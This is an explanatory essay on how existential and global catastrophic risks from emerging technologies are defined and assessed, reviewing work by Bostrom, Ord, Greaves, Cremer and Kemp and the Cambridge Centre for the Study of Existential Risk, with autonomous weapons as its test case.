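# Existential and civilisational risk from emerging technologies: definitions, irreversible outcomes and the case of autonomous weapons

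## What is being judged, and where the method comes from

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become, and an existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe. Researchers also study global catastrophic risks, a wider class that covers severe worldwide harm whether or not humanity recovers. Both terms apply to natural events such as asteroid impacts, but since the mid-twentieth century much of the worry has been about technology, first nuclear weapons and then engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons.

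Anyone who assesses one of these technologies has to judge whether it could end humanity or bring down civilisation and, if civilisation did fall, whether the survivors could undo the damage. They usually have to do this before anyone has used the technology on a large scale, because after a catastrophe it would be too late to prevent it.

### Why a technology is harder to judge than an asteroid

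Asteroid strikes have left a record. Geologists count and date craters, astronomers catalogue orbits, and together they estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth very roughly once every half a million years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. The figure is open to dispute, but researchers know what kind of evidence would improve it. Volcanologists estimate the frequency of eruptions in much the same way, using layers of ash.

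A new technology has no such record, so nobody can estimate the risk of a pandemic from an engineered virus by working out how often they have happened. People also choose whether to build the technology, how much of it to build and who may have it, so its probability of causing a disaster depends on policy and on competition between states. Publishing a forecast can also change that probability, whereas publishing an estimate about an asteroid does not change its orbit. A warning about a weapon may lead one government to restrict it and convince another that it must have one.

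Human choices can make a prediction wrong, as a case from 1960 shows. The Hindustan Times article *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* recounts how the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues modelled the growth of the world's population. They predicted in *Science* that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They had far more data than an assessor of a new technology ever gets, but the prediction failed because people began having fewer children. Researchers who gathered in Vienna to mark the date argued over whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse, and some feared that dire predictions about AI work as advertising for its power.

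### From the atomic scientists to the first institutes

The first serious attempt to judge whether a technology could end life on Earth concerned the atomic bomb, and it came before the bomb had been tested. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the bomb's theory, raised the possibility that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere, which would then spread around the planet. He and his colleagues compared the rate at which fusing nuclei would release energy with the rate at which the hot gas would lose it as radiation. The losses were larger, so any such reaction would die out. A written version of the argument from 1946 reached the same conclusion but recommended more work because the experimental evidence was limited.

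This judgement was made without a record of frequencies, and it seems to have been sound. The case was also unusually easy, because the answer depended on physics alone and no later human decision could change it. Whether the bombs would destroy civilisation through war depended on people, and physicists could not calculate that. Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb took that question to the public. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945 and two years later put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, with midnight standing for catastrophe. In January 2026, the Hindustan Times reports, the *Bulletin* moved the clock to 85 seconds before midnight, citing climate change, nuclear weapons and emerging technologies. The setting expresses a panel's judgement and cannot be converted into a probability.

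For decades the subject was mostly nuclear risk, until two books widened it. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, argued that biotechnology and other new fields would enable small groups to do enormous damage, and he gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge, complained that governments and courts neglected disasters that were unlikely but would do vast harm. He wanted them to apply cost-benefit analysis to these disasters, as they do to lesser dangers. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had defined existential risk in a 2002 essay, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute, which closed in 2024, was the field's first well-known academic centre.

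### The Cambridge centre

In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge with Huw Price, the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Their stated aim, quoted on CSER's *About us* page, was to turn a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources to "the task of ensuring that our own species has a long-term future". The centre's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. It studies biological risks, environmental risks, AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

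The same page gives the centre's first aim as reducing the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". This wording treats collapse as an outcome worth preventing in its own right and leaves open whether a collapse must be permanent to count. CSER's home page used the same pairing in May 2024, but by November of that year it had a new headline about "existential and global catastrophic risks". The newer wording still covers collapse, as an existential risk if nobody could recover from it and as a global catastrophic risk if people could recover but the harm was worldwide. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a page on the centre's influence, still uses the older pairing.

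That page also says that when data run short, the centre's researchers use structured expert elicitation, in which they consult specialists under a procedure designed to control for the specialists' biases. In a typical version, each expert first gives an estimate alone, then sees the others' reasoning and may revise. This stops the most senior or most confident person from setting the answer, though it does not create evidence where none exists. The university also credits the centre with practical influence, including the creation of an All-Party Parliamentary Group on Future Generations at Westminster. This is an institution's account of its own success, which is a reason to discount it a little.

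Since 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside the Centre for Human-inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER launched in 2016. CSER's director in 2026 is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who came from the University of Helsinki in March 2025. The Institute's profile *Sonja Amadae* lists her subjects as nuclear war and security, climate change and collective action, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* page carried her warning that a new nuclear arms race may be under way. In the University's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, she says that the biggest challenge is cynicism and the sense that present trajectories are inevitable, and that moving into existential risk research has made her more optimistic.

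### What the centre has said about the misuse of AI

The centre deals with autonomous weapons mainly as part of its interest in the misuse of AI, which goes back at least to 2018. In February of that year it was one of several organisations behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report of about 100 pages on digital, physical and political security. The University of Cambridge lists the Future of Humanity Institute, the AI company OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, among the other contributors. According to DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018), the report's warnings included automated hacking, driverless cars made to crash and commercial drones turned into targeted weapons.

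In June 2026 the centre returned to the subject with a report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to Anadolu Agency's summary, the researchers argue that AI is a dual-use technology, because the abilities that speed up drug discovery also help criminals, terrorist groups and hostile states. They consider cybercrime perhaps the most immediate danger, since AI systems can search for flaws in software, write malicious code and produce convincing phishing messages in many languages, so attackers need less skill. They also worry about realistic fake video and audio at election time, and about AI agents, programs that carry out long sequences of actions with so little supervision that people have fewer chances to step in. They are more guarded about biological and chemical weapons, where they think current models remain limited but future ones may need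 stronger oversight.

Anadolu's summary covers autonomous weapons in one clause, the report's warning that more capable AI could accelerate their military use. Anadolu adds that commercially available AI might eventually reach armed groups as well as governments and increase the speed, scale and precision of conflicts, but it attributes this to unnamed "security experts" and not to the Cambridge researchers. It also does not give the report's title or authors. The summary is weak evidence on whether these weapons threaten civilisation, because it includes only a claim about the pace of adoption, with no estimate of deaths and no explanation of how faster adoption would lead to collapse.

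The researchers recommend safety testing before release, more openness about frontier systems and closer cooperation between governments, developers and security specialists. They do not call for a halt to AI development. They also argue that the world has only a short time to prepare, and an assessor would want to know when that time runs out and why.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) provides firmer support for several of the misuse claims. An AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The 2018 warning about hacking has therefore largely come true, although the report calls it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. On weapons of mass destruction, AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory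 instructions, but it is still unclear how much material obstacles hold people back. In experiments, AI-written content can match human writing at changing beliefs, but its documented use for manipulation is not yet widespread.

All of this is harmful, and some of it could be very serious, but it doesn't show that civilisation could fall. Several steps lie between a criminal group breaking into hospital computers and a society that can no longer feed itself, and an assessor has to supply and defend each one.

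### The vocabulary of risk

The terms for doing so come from the study of ordinary accidents and disasters. On an icy front step, the ice is the *hazard*, the thing that does the damage. *Vulnerability* is the weakness that lets it do damage, such as a missing handrail or the brittle bones of the old man who lives there. *Exposure* means the people and systems within the hazard's reach, here the old man, his visitors and whoever delivers the post. *Severity* is how bad the result would be, from a bruise to a broken hip, and *probability* is how likely that result is over a stated period, such as one winter.

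The first three terms matter because each points to a different remedy. Salt removes the hazard, a handrail reduces the vulnerability, and sending visitors to the back door cuts the exposure. The last two combine into a standard measure, expected harm, which multiplies the severity of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm and has a probability of 0.3, while a broken hip counts as 200 units and has a probability of 0.01. The expected harm for the winter is

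$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 200 = 2.3$$

and almost all of it comes from the rare result. Posner's complaint about governments rests on the same arithmetic.

The analogy fails in two places. People learn from ordinary accidents, as the household does when it buys salt after a fall, but there is no next time after extinction. Multiplying probability by severity doesn't show whether people can repair a loss, so an assessor has to ask that separately.

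The other failure concerns intent. Ice is no more likely to form on a step without a handrail, but an attacker looks for weaknesses. When the hazard is a weapon in somebody's hands, a weakness can raise both the severity of an attack and the probability that anyone attempts it, so an assessor who estimates the two independently will tend to underestimate the risk.

### The five steps

With these terms in hand, the assessment of a technology runs in this order:

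1. **Choose a definition.** Decide which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe and which as a global catastrophe.
2. **Say what counts as collapse.** State how much of its institutions, production and population a civilisation must lose, how fast and for how long.
3. **Test for reversibility.** Ask whether any realistic course of events leads back to something comparably good.
4. **Find the point of no return.** Identify the last moment at which available action could still prevent the irreversible outcome, which may come well before any visible harm.
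5. **Estimate the likelihood.** Put a probability, or at least a defensible range, on the outcome over a stated period.

Likelihood comes last because an event must be defined before anyone can estimate its probability. If one expert puts the risk from a technology at 1% and another at 20%, they may disagree about how likely the same outcome is, or the second may be including collapses from which people recover. Nobody can tell which until both have done the first four steps.

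Autonomous weapons are a hard test of the procedure because they might lead to catastrophe in different ways. They could kill huge numbers of people directly. They could draw nuclear powers into a war in which nuclear weapons would cause most of the deaths. Or they could let a small group seize power and keep it permanently, perhaps with few deaths. In that last case, the verdict would depend almost entirely on the third step.

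## Choosing a definition of existential and catastrophic risk

A permanent world dictatorship that killed few people would be an existential catastrophe under some definitions but not even a global catastrophe under others. Most current definitions descend from one Nick Bostrom published in 2002, which later authors changed to deal with cases it handled badly.

### Bostrom's two definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly they affect each person (intensity). Scope could be personal, local or global. Intensity could be endurable or terminal, where terminal means killing the victims or crippling them irreversibly. For example, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom formally defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome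 would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

A definition that requires permanent harm excludes some very severe catastrophes. Bostrom classed both a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that both would be extremely horrible and that "endurable" did not mean acceptable.

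His grid seemed to class ageing as global and terminal because it kills people everywhere, yet ageing doesn't threaten the species, since each generation replaces the last. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) traces a later enlargement of the grid to this case. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the definition, and by then the grid had five levels of scope. Above "global" were "trans-generational", for harm to many generations, and "pan-generational", for harm to all or almost all future ones. Severity ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. A fatal car crash is crushing and personal, a short-lived global tyranny is crushing and global, and ageing is crushing and trans-generational. Existential risks are crushing and pan-generational, so a global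 tyranny is an existential catastrophe only if it lasts.

The revised definition has two parts. The first is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of "humans" because our descendants might evolve or alter themselves into another species without anything having gone wrong. He added "premature" because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy, and he would call that a success if people had by then achieved a reasonably large part of what they could. The second part is "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", to which he added the word "desirable".

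Bostrom replaced his earlier classes of catastrophe (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with new ones that refer to technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation may collapse for good, level off, or go through an endless cycle of collapse and recovery.
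- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". One example is a rich and capable world of machines that have replaced people and have no consciousness.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

A permanent dictatorship would count as stagnation if it blocked further technology, and possibly as flawed realisation if it did not. Bostrom was less sure about a permanent collapse, because he thought people would probably rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse therefore has to explain why people would not rebuild.

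Bostrom distinguishes sharply between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the bigger difference was between the two wars, because only the second would wipe out all later history, whereas most people think it is between peace and the first war. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. A disaster that kills 2 billion people and leaves the future intact would remove about one five-millionth of those lives. This calculation depends on the assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that it makes no difference when people live, which critics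 of the definition reject.

### Replacing permanence with expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute, started from the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They thought this too narrow. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. On the simple definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. On Bostrom's definition it is the takeover, which they thought was right because the takeover did most of the damage, by making it only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

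Bostrom's definition also has a problem if we change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, and it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. But if it was not one, the definition leaves out an event we should want to prevent for the same reasons. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees. Under the definition they proposed, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large share of expected value.

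Expected value is calculated like the expected harm of the icy step, but with possible futures in place of injuries. By "value", Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean whatever we care about and want in the world. The takeover destroys most of the expected value, whatever happens later. If the regime then closes off the last hope of escape, humanity loses most of what was left, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape, expected value rises sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential *eucatastrophe*, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

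*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) again defines existential catastrophe in terms of potential, but more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It does not need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct species has no potential left. Ord groups existential catastrophes by their lasting outcome: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. A remote chance of recovery may remain, he explains in a passage quoted by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, as long as "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". He deliberately left that threshold vague and chose not to specify exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

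A catastrophe in Ord's sense can happen without anyone suffering at the time. If humanity could become far better than it is now, an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress would be one. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child feels no immediate harm, but the choice may have determined the rest of their life.

### What happens, or what people could expect

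Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge an event by its actual results or by what people could expect when it happened. She starts with actual results, which would make an existential catastrophe any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could apply this definition with certainty, because in the years after a global takeover nobody would know whether it was permanent. The definition also covers too much. If helping a stranger across the road changed who met whom, and therefore who was born, and this led to a permanent tyranny a century later, the help would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd. Counting only the harm within the event itself, as people do with the deaths in a tsunami, would exclude such acts, but then the takeover would hardly count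 either, since most of its harm falls on later generations.

She prefers a definition that uses expectations. Let $E[V]$ be the expected value of the future as things stand, $E_C[V]$ its expected value if event $C$ happens, and $E_X[V]$ its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

The left side is the loss from the event, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The fraction $\alpha$ must be large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and she accepts the imprecision because the concept is vague.

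One of her cases is a global dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 as things stand, 5 under a lasting dictatorship and 0 after extinction, and that an overthrow would restore it to 100. After the takeover, the future's expected value is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. The loss is about 94% of the loss from extinction, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe with either value of $\alpha$.

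The same case shows why the meaning of "potential" matters. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, the 1% chance keeps it at 100 and the takeover destroys no potential. Even extinction might not destroy any, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. "Potential" could also mean the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. That reading excludes many of the scenarios that worry people, such as a lasting dictatorship, because they result from humanity not acting well. Greaves concludes that the only sound reading of "potential" is expected value, which makes the two kinds of definition equivalent.

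### Whose probabilities

An expected value needs probabilities, and Bostrom disagrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord about which kind to use. Bostrom used the best subjective estimate available at the time, so he counted the ignition of the atmosphere, which Teller worried about during the war, as a real existential risk even though it was physically impossible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind.

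Greaves tests the choice on a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and advanced AI makes it permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else hopes to overthrow it, which is a reasonable hope given their evidence. Years later the public discovers the truth. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it. But if we calculate expected value using the probabilities that the public's evidence supports, it falls sharply on the day of the discovery. Ordinary conditional probability gives the same result, because the discovery is strong evidence that the future is bleak.

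She solves this by asking what the discovery would cause. She uses an operation called *counterfactual imaging*, which takes each possible world where the event doesn't happen and moves its probability to the worlds that would have resulted if it had happened, leaving the past as it was. Discovering a lock-in doesn't create one, so worlds with a lock-in stay locked in, the rest become worlds where people have misleading evidence of one, and expected value barely changes.

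The alternative is to use objective chances of the kind found in large-scale descriptions of politics and society. President Kennedy seemed to mean this kind of chance when he put the probability of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". On this approach, the chance of recovery falls when the dictatorship takes over, whether anyone knows it or not. Greaves prefers probabilities based on evidence, mainly because using objective chances requires someone to decide which level of description sets them. Her choice also has a drawback. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010 and everyone knew it, its probability in 2023 would already be 1. Supposing that it happened would then leave all other probabilities unchanged, so an assessor would have to use the evidence from before the takeover to call it a catastrophe.

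Greaves puts permanence back into the definition to exclude a case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people during this century, after which life returns to normal. In her preferred definition, the event brings about "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". This seems to revive the difficulty that Cotton-Barratt and Ord raised, because if people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent. The condition works only if "permanent" also refers to what people could expect at the time. The third step of the assessment covers what makes a loss permanent in practice.

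### Thresholds for a global catastrophe

Definitions of global catastrophic risk require less philosophy, because many are based on the number of deaths. In the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger require at least a billion deaths (Goff, 2025).

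The highest of these figures is a hundred times the lowest, and real events fall between them. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of those alive. It therefore counts as a global catastrophe under the 10 million threshold but falls well below the 10% threshold. An economic disaster could pass the monetary threshold without killing anyone, and inflation makes that threshold easier to pass every year.

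The US Congress defined these risks without numbers in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* quotes the Act's definition of existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The summary of an earlier version, in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), used the words "harm, set back, or destroy". The final text omits "destroy", but destroying civilisation would presumably still count as significantly harming it.

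Bostrom and Ord would both call a permanent collapse or a permanent dictatorship existential, but under American law either can be at most a global catastrophic risk. The practical effect may be small, because the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment of both existential and global catastrophic risks. The threats they must consider include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies, according to PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has since published its first assessment.

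### Four cases

The definitions are easiest to compare by applying them to particular events. This section uses four: a drone war that kills 50 million people, a nuclear war that kills 2 billion before civilisation recovers 300 years later, a permanent world dictatorship with few deaths, and extinction. The nuclear death toll is within the range of published estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one study in which more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, mostly from famine, though another team of modellers expects less smoke and milder effects.

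| Case | Extinction only (US Act, "existential risk") | Permanent loss of potential (Bostrom 2013, Ord) | Loss of expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Global catastrophe (10% of the population dead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone war, 50 million dead | No | No | No, unless it makes a lasting loss much more likely | No (about 0.6%) |
| Nuclear war, 2 billion dead, recovery after 300 years | No | No | Depends on the chance of recovery after the war | Yes (about 24%) |
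| Permanent world dictatorship, few deaths | No | Yes, if people lose most of what they could have had | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Extinction | Yes | Yes, if premature | Yes, if the future would have been good | Yes |

The four tests are so demanding that the drone war fails all of them, even though it would kill about as many people as some of the worst wars in history. It would easily pass the 10 million threshold and would very probably meet the looser wording of the US Act.

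Whether the nuclear war is an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition depends on the survivors' chance of rebuilding, which the description of the case leaves out. In the same invented units, recovery is worth 99, because three centuries are lost, and failure to recover is worth 5. If the survivors had a 90% chance of rebuilding, the expected value after the war is $0.9 \times 99 + 0.1 \times 5 = 89.6$, a loss of about 10%, and the war is not an existential catastrophe. If they had a 30% chance, the expected value is 33.2, a loss of about 67%, which is enough if $\alpha$ is 50% but not if it is 90%. Under Bostrom's definition, the war was never an existential catastrophe, because civilisation recovered, but nobody living in the first century after the war could have known that.

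The definitions differ most on the dictatorship. Those that count deaths or cover only extinction exclude it. It qualifies under the other two, but only after someone has judged how much people lost. Humanity might lose very little under a permanent world government that left its citizens free and prosperous. Bostrom describes extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive classes, but says that identifying a flawed realisation requires a value judgement.

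All four definitions include extinction, though for different reasons. Under the expected-value definition, extinction matters because it prevents a good future, but Greaves notes that some people dispute that the future would be good. They may give preventing suffering much more weight than happiness, or think that humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. Torres also found a problem with Bostrom's wording. Suppose that digital minds copied from one religious extremist exterminate humanity, then build a flourishing civilisation across the galaxy. Intelligent life that began on Earth would have neither died out nor lost its potential, so under Bostrom's definition, read literally, no existential catastrophe would have occurred.

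### The objection that the definitions assume too much

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant definitions depend on a moral outlook that few people share. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER, so the criticism came from inside the field. They call the outlook the *techno-utopian approach* and say that it has three parts. Transhumanism is the view that exploring forms of life beyond the present human one has value. Under total utilitarianism, we should maximise total well-being. Under strong longtermism, we should in some situations choose whatever is best for the far future.

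Cremer and Kemp's best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's definition it has suffered an existential catastrophe, the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, because it never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They note that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists of any kind, and total utilitarians are only a subset of those. They concede that researchers have collected little evidence on what the wider public thinks.

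Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's decision to leave "potential" undefined. He treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a loss of potential, but they think he never explains why someone who cares most about equality or virtue should agree. He also wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. But people can't know whether they have protected their potential before deciding what it is. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's explicit commitments are in one way better than a definition that looks neutral, because readers can see them and disagree.

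They also object that the definitions don't say how severe the destruction has to be, how probable, or how likely to be permanent, so in practice two assessors could study the same technology and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. They distrust the line between existential and merely global catastrophes, because nobody knows enough about how societies work to tell which disasters would change humanity's long-term course. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to this line on moral grounds, arguing that Bostrom's scheme ranks mass suffering lower if people survive it.

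Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields. *Extinction ethics* would study how good or bad human extinction would be, and *existential ethics* would compare different forms of society and the futures they lead to. The study of *catastrophic risks* would deal with what makes global disasters more likely, and the study of *extinction risks* with what could kill everyone. The last two could then proceed as sciences while the moral arguments continued. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review is an example of how this might work, as he limits it as far as possible to the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?"

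Defenders of the broader definitions have several answers, though some predate the criticism. Bostrom argued in 2013 that one need not be a utilitarian to care about existential risk. He cited the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. He added that people might have a duty to pass on what they inherited, or might favour prevention after democratic deliberation. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction, but deny that those views also make the far future an overwhelming priority. Bostrom's arguments do little to show that they do.

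Bostrom also argued that if we are unsure what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to find out, which means avoiding every existential catastrophe. This is a strong argument for avoiding extinction, which would leave no one to reconsider what is valuable. It is weaker for a society that has peacefully given up technology, because its members can still think about what they value and may have good reasons for their choice.

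Greaves, writing after Cremer and Kemp but about value-free definitions in general, doubts that removing the moral language would help. Apart from extinction, she knows of no purely descriptive definition. She would keep "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term and use it to pick out events that deserve a separate, more factual analysis, such as a lock-in that depends on AI. Although Cremer and Kemp would begin with the causes of disaster rather than its value, they and Greaves all want those causes studied without first settling the ethics.

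On balance, the objection is strongest against Bostrom's use of technological maturity and weaker against Ord's wording, which one can adopt without sharing his hopes for the future. Separating causes from ethics also works better for some of the four cases than for others. Researchers can estimate how many people a drone war or a nuclear war would kill without any theory of value. They can estimate how long a dictatorship would last, but they can't call it an existential catastrophe without saying what its subjects have lost. An assessor who openly states what that loss is has answered much of the criticism.

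### Which definition for which purpose

Extinction is the right concept for research into what could kill everyone and for much public communication. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves advise people to say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean, because everyone understands the term. As Cremer and Kemp point out, journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe as an estimate of extinction. Using the plainer term would have prevented this mistake.

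A definition based on a threshold of deaths is more useful to governments planning food reserves or hospital capacity, since they need to prepare for a nuclear war whether or not civilisation would recover in 300 years. For comparing disasters across centuries, a threshold set as a share of the population is more useful than a fixed number of deaths. The US Act's wording is too loose for measurement, but it allows officials to consider harms that a death count would miss.

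Expected value suits decisions people must make before they know the outcome. Someone deciding whether to resist a takeover can't wait a thousand years to see if it was permanent. But every verdict then depends on the choice of $\alpha$ and on probabilities that may be little better than guesses.

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are easier to use for classifying outcomes because they require a judgement about permanence and loss but no calculation. They also cover the permanent seizure of power, one of the three routes from autonomous weapons to catastrophe. An assessor of these weapons therefore does best to ask whether the loss would be permanent and drastic, and to report expected deaths separately so that the assessment still includes a war that kills 50 million people.

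## How the Cambridge centre describes the collapse of civilisation

An assessor who has defined catastrophe must also define the collapse of civilisation. CSER's researchers define collapse in several ways but largely agree about how it would happen. They give more weight to failures that spread through essential systems than to a single overwhelming event.

### What a society would have to lose

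In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter influentially defined collapse as the loss of much of a society's political and social complexity within a few decades. Complexity here means how many specialised roles people fill, how many levels of authority there are, and how much people trade and communicate. The definition does not require any deaths. The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Collapse* (2005), also counted a drastic and long-lasting fall in population over a wide area, whether or not complexity fell with it.

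Population and institutions don't always fall together. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, yet most kingdoms and the Church survived. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with little immediate loss of life. Which of these events looks like a collapse depends on whether collapse is judged by deaths or by failed states.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines societal collapse as significant political fragmentation or state failure, together with a relatively rapid, lasting and significant loss of capital and "systems identity". An assessor could map the territory that no government controls and estimate how much infrastructure and machinery a society had lost. Identity is harder to measure, because someone has to judge whether what remains is still the same society, working in much the same way. Collapse under this definition can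 lead to mass death but does not require it.

Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, describe civilisation as a cluster of "sociotechnological systems", meaning people and the technology they use. They list three signs of a global catastrophe, which are the failure of such critical global systems, a sudden disaster that governments and companies together can't control, and very large harm such as a sharp fall in world population. Several of the centre's researchers have since used a plainer test for global collapse, which is whether the world's systems rapidly lose the ability to provide most people with the material means of survival.

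| Definition | What people lose | What an assessor would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Complexity | Specialised occupations, levels of government and volume of trade, over a few decades |
| Diamond | Population, complexity or both | Population figures and the same signs of complexity, over a wide area |
| Kemp and colleagues | Political unity or working states, plus capital and identity | Territory without a government, destroyed infrastructure, and a judgement about identity |
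| Beard and colleagues | Critical global systems | Output and reach of food, energy, health and transport systems |
| Subsistence test | The means of survival for most people | The share of people who can still get enough food, water and shelter |

*Climate Endgame* uses a separate set of terms to grade risks by death toll. *Global decimation risk* is the probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population, and *global catastrophic risk* is the probability of losing 25%. Both also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and apply to a period of years or decades. *Extinction risk* is the probability of losing everyone. The 25% threshold is now about 2.05 billion deaths, so the earlier example of a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people would fall just short of it.

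Kemp and colleagues chose 10% to mark a loss with a historical precedent and 25% for one without, and they call both figures partly arbitrary. A pandemic that killed a billion people without disrupting food or power supplies would meet neither definition. An assessor therefore has to estimate deaths and measure how well these systems are working. The scheme has no grade for existential risk because, as Cremer and Kemp also argued, that term depends on what people value in the long run.

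A sensible combined definition of collapse for judging a technology is a large, fast and lasting loss of the institutions, production and population that keep complex societies going. An assessor can make this precise by choosing figures in advance. They might require that half of all states stop functioning, food production falls by a third, a tenth of the population dies within ten years, and none of these losses is reversed within 50 years. Other figures would be just as defensible, but an assessor who sets none can call almost any disaster a collapse afterwards.

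### From one failure to a worldwide one

Most failures stay local, and a country can lose a harvest or a power grid without endangering people on other continents. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024), a paper by CSER researchers that first appeared in 2018, offers a way to trace how a failure could become global. It divides any scenario into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. In its asteroid example, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins the global food system.

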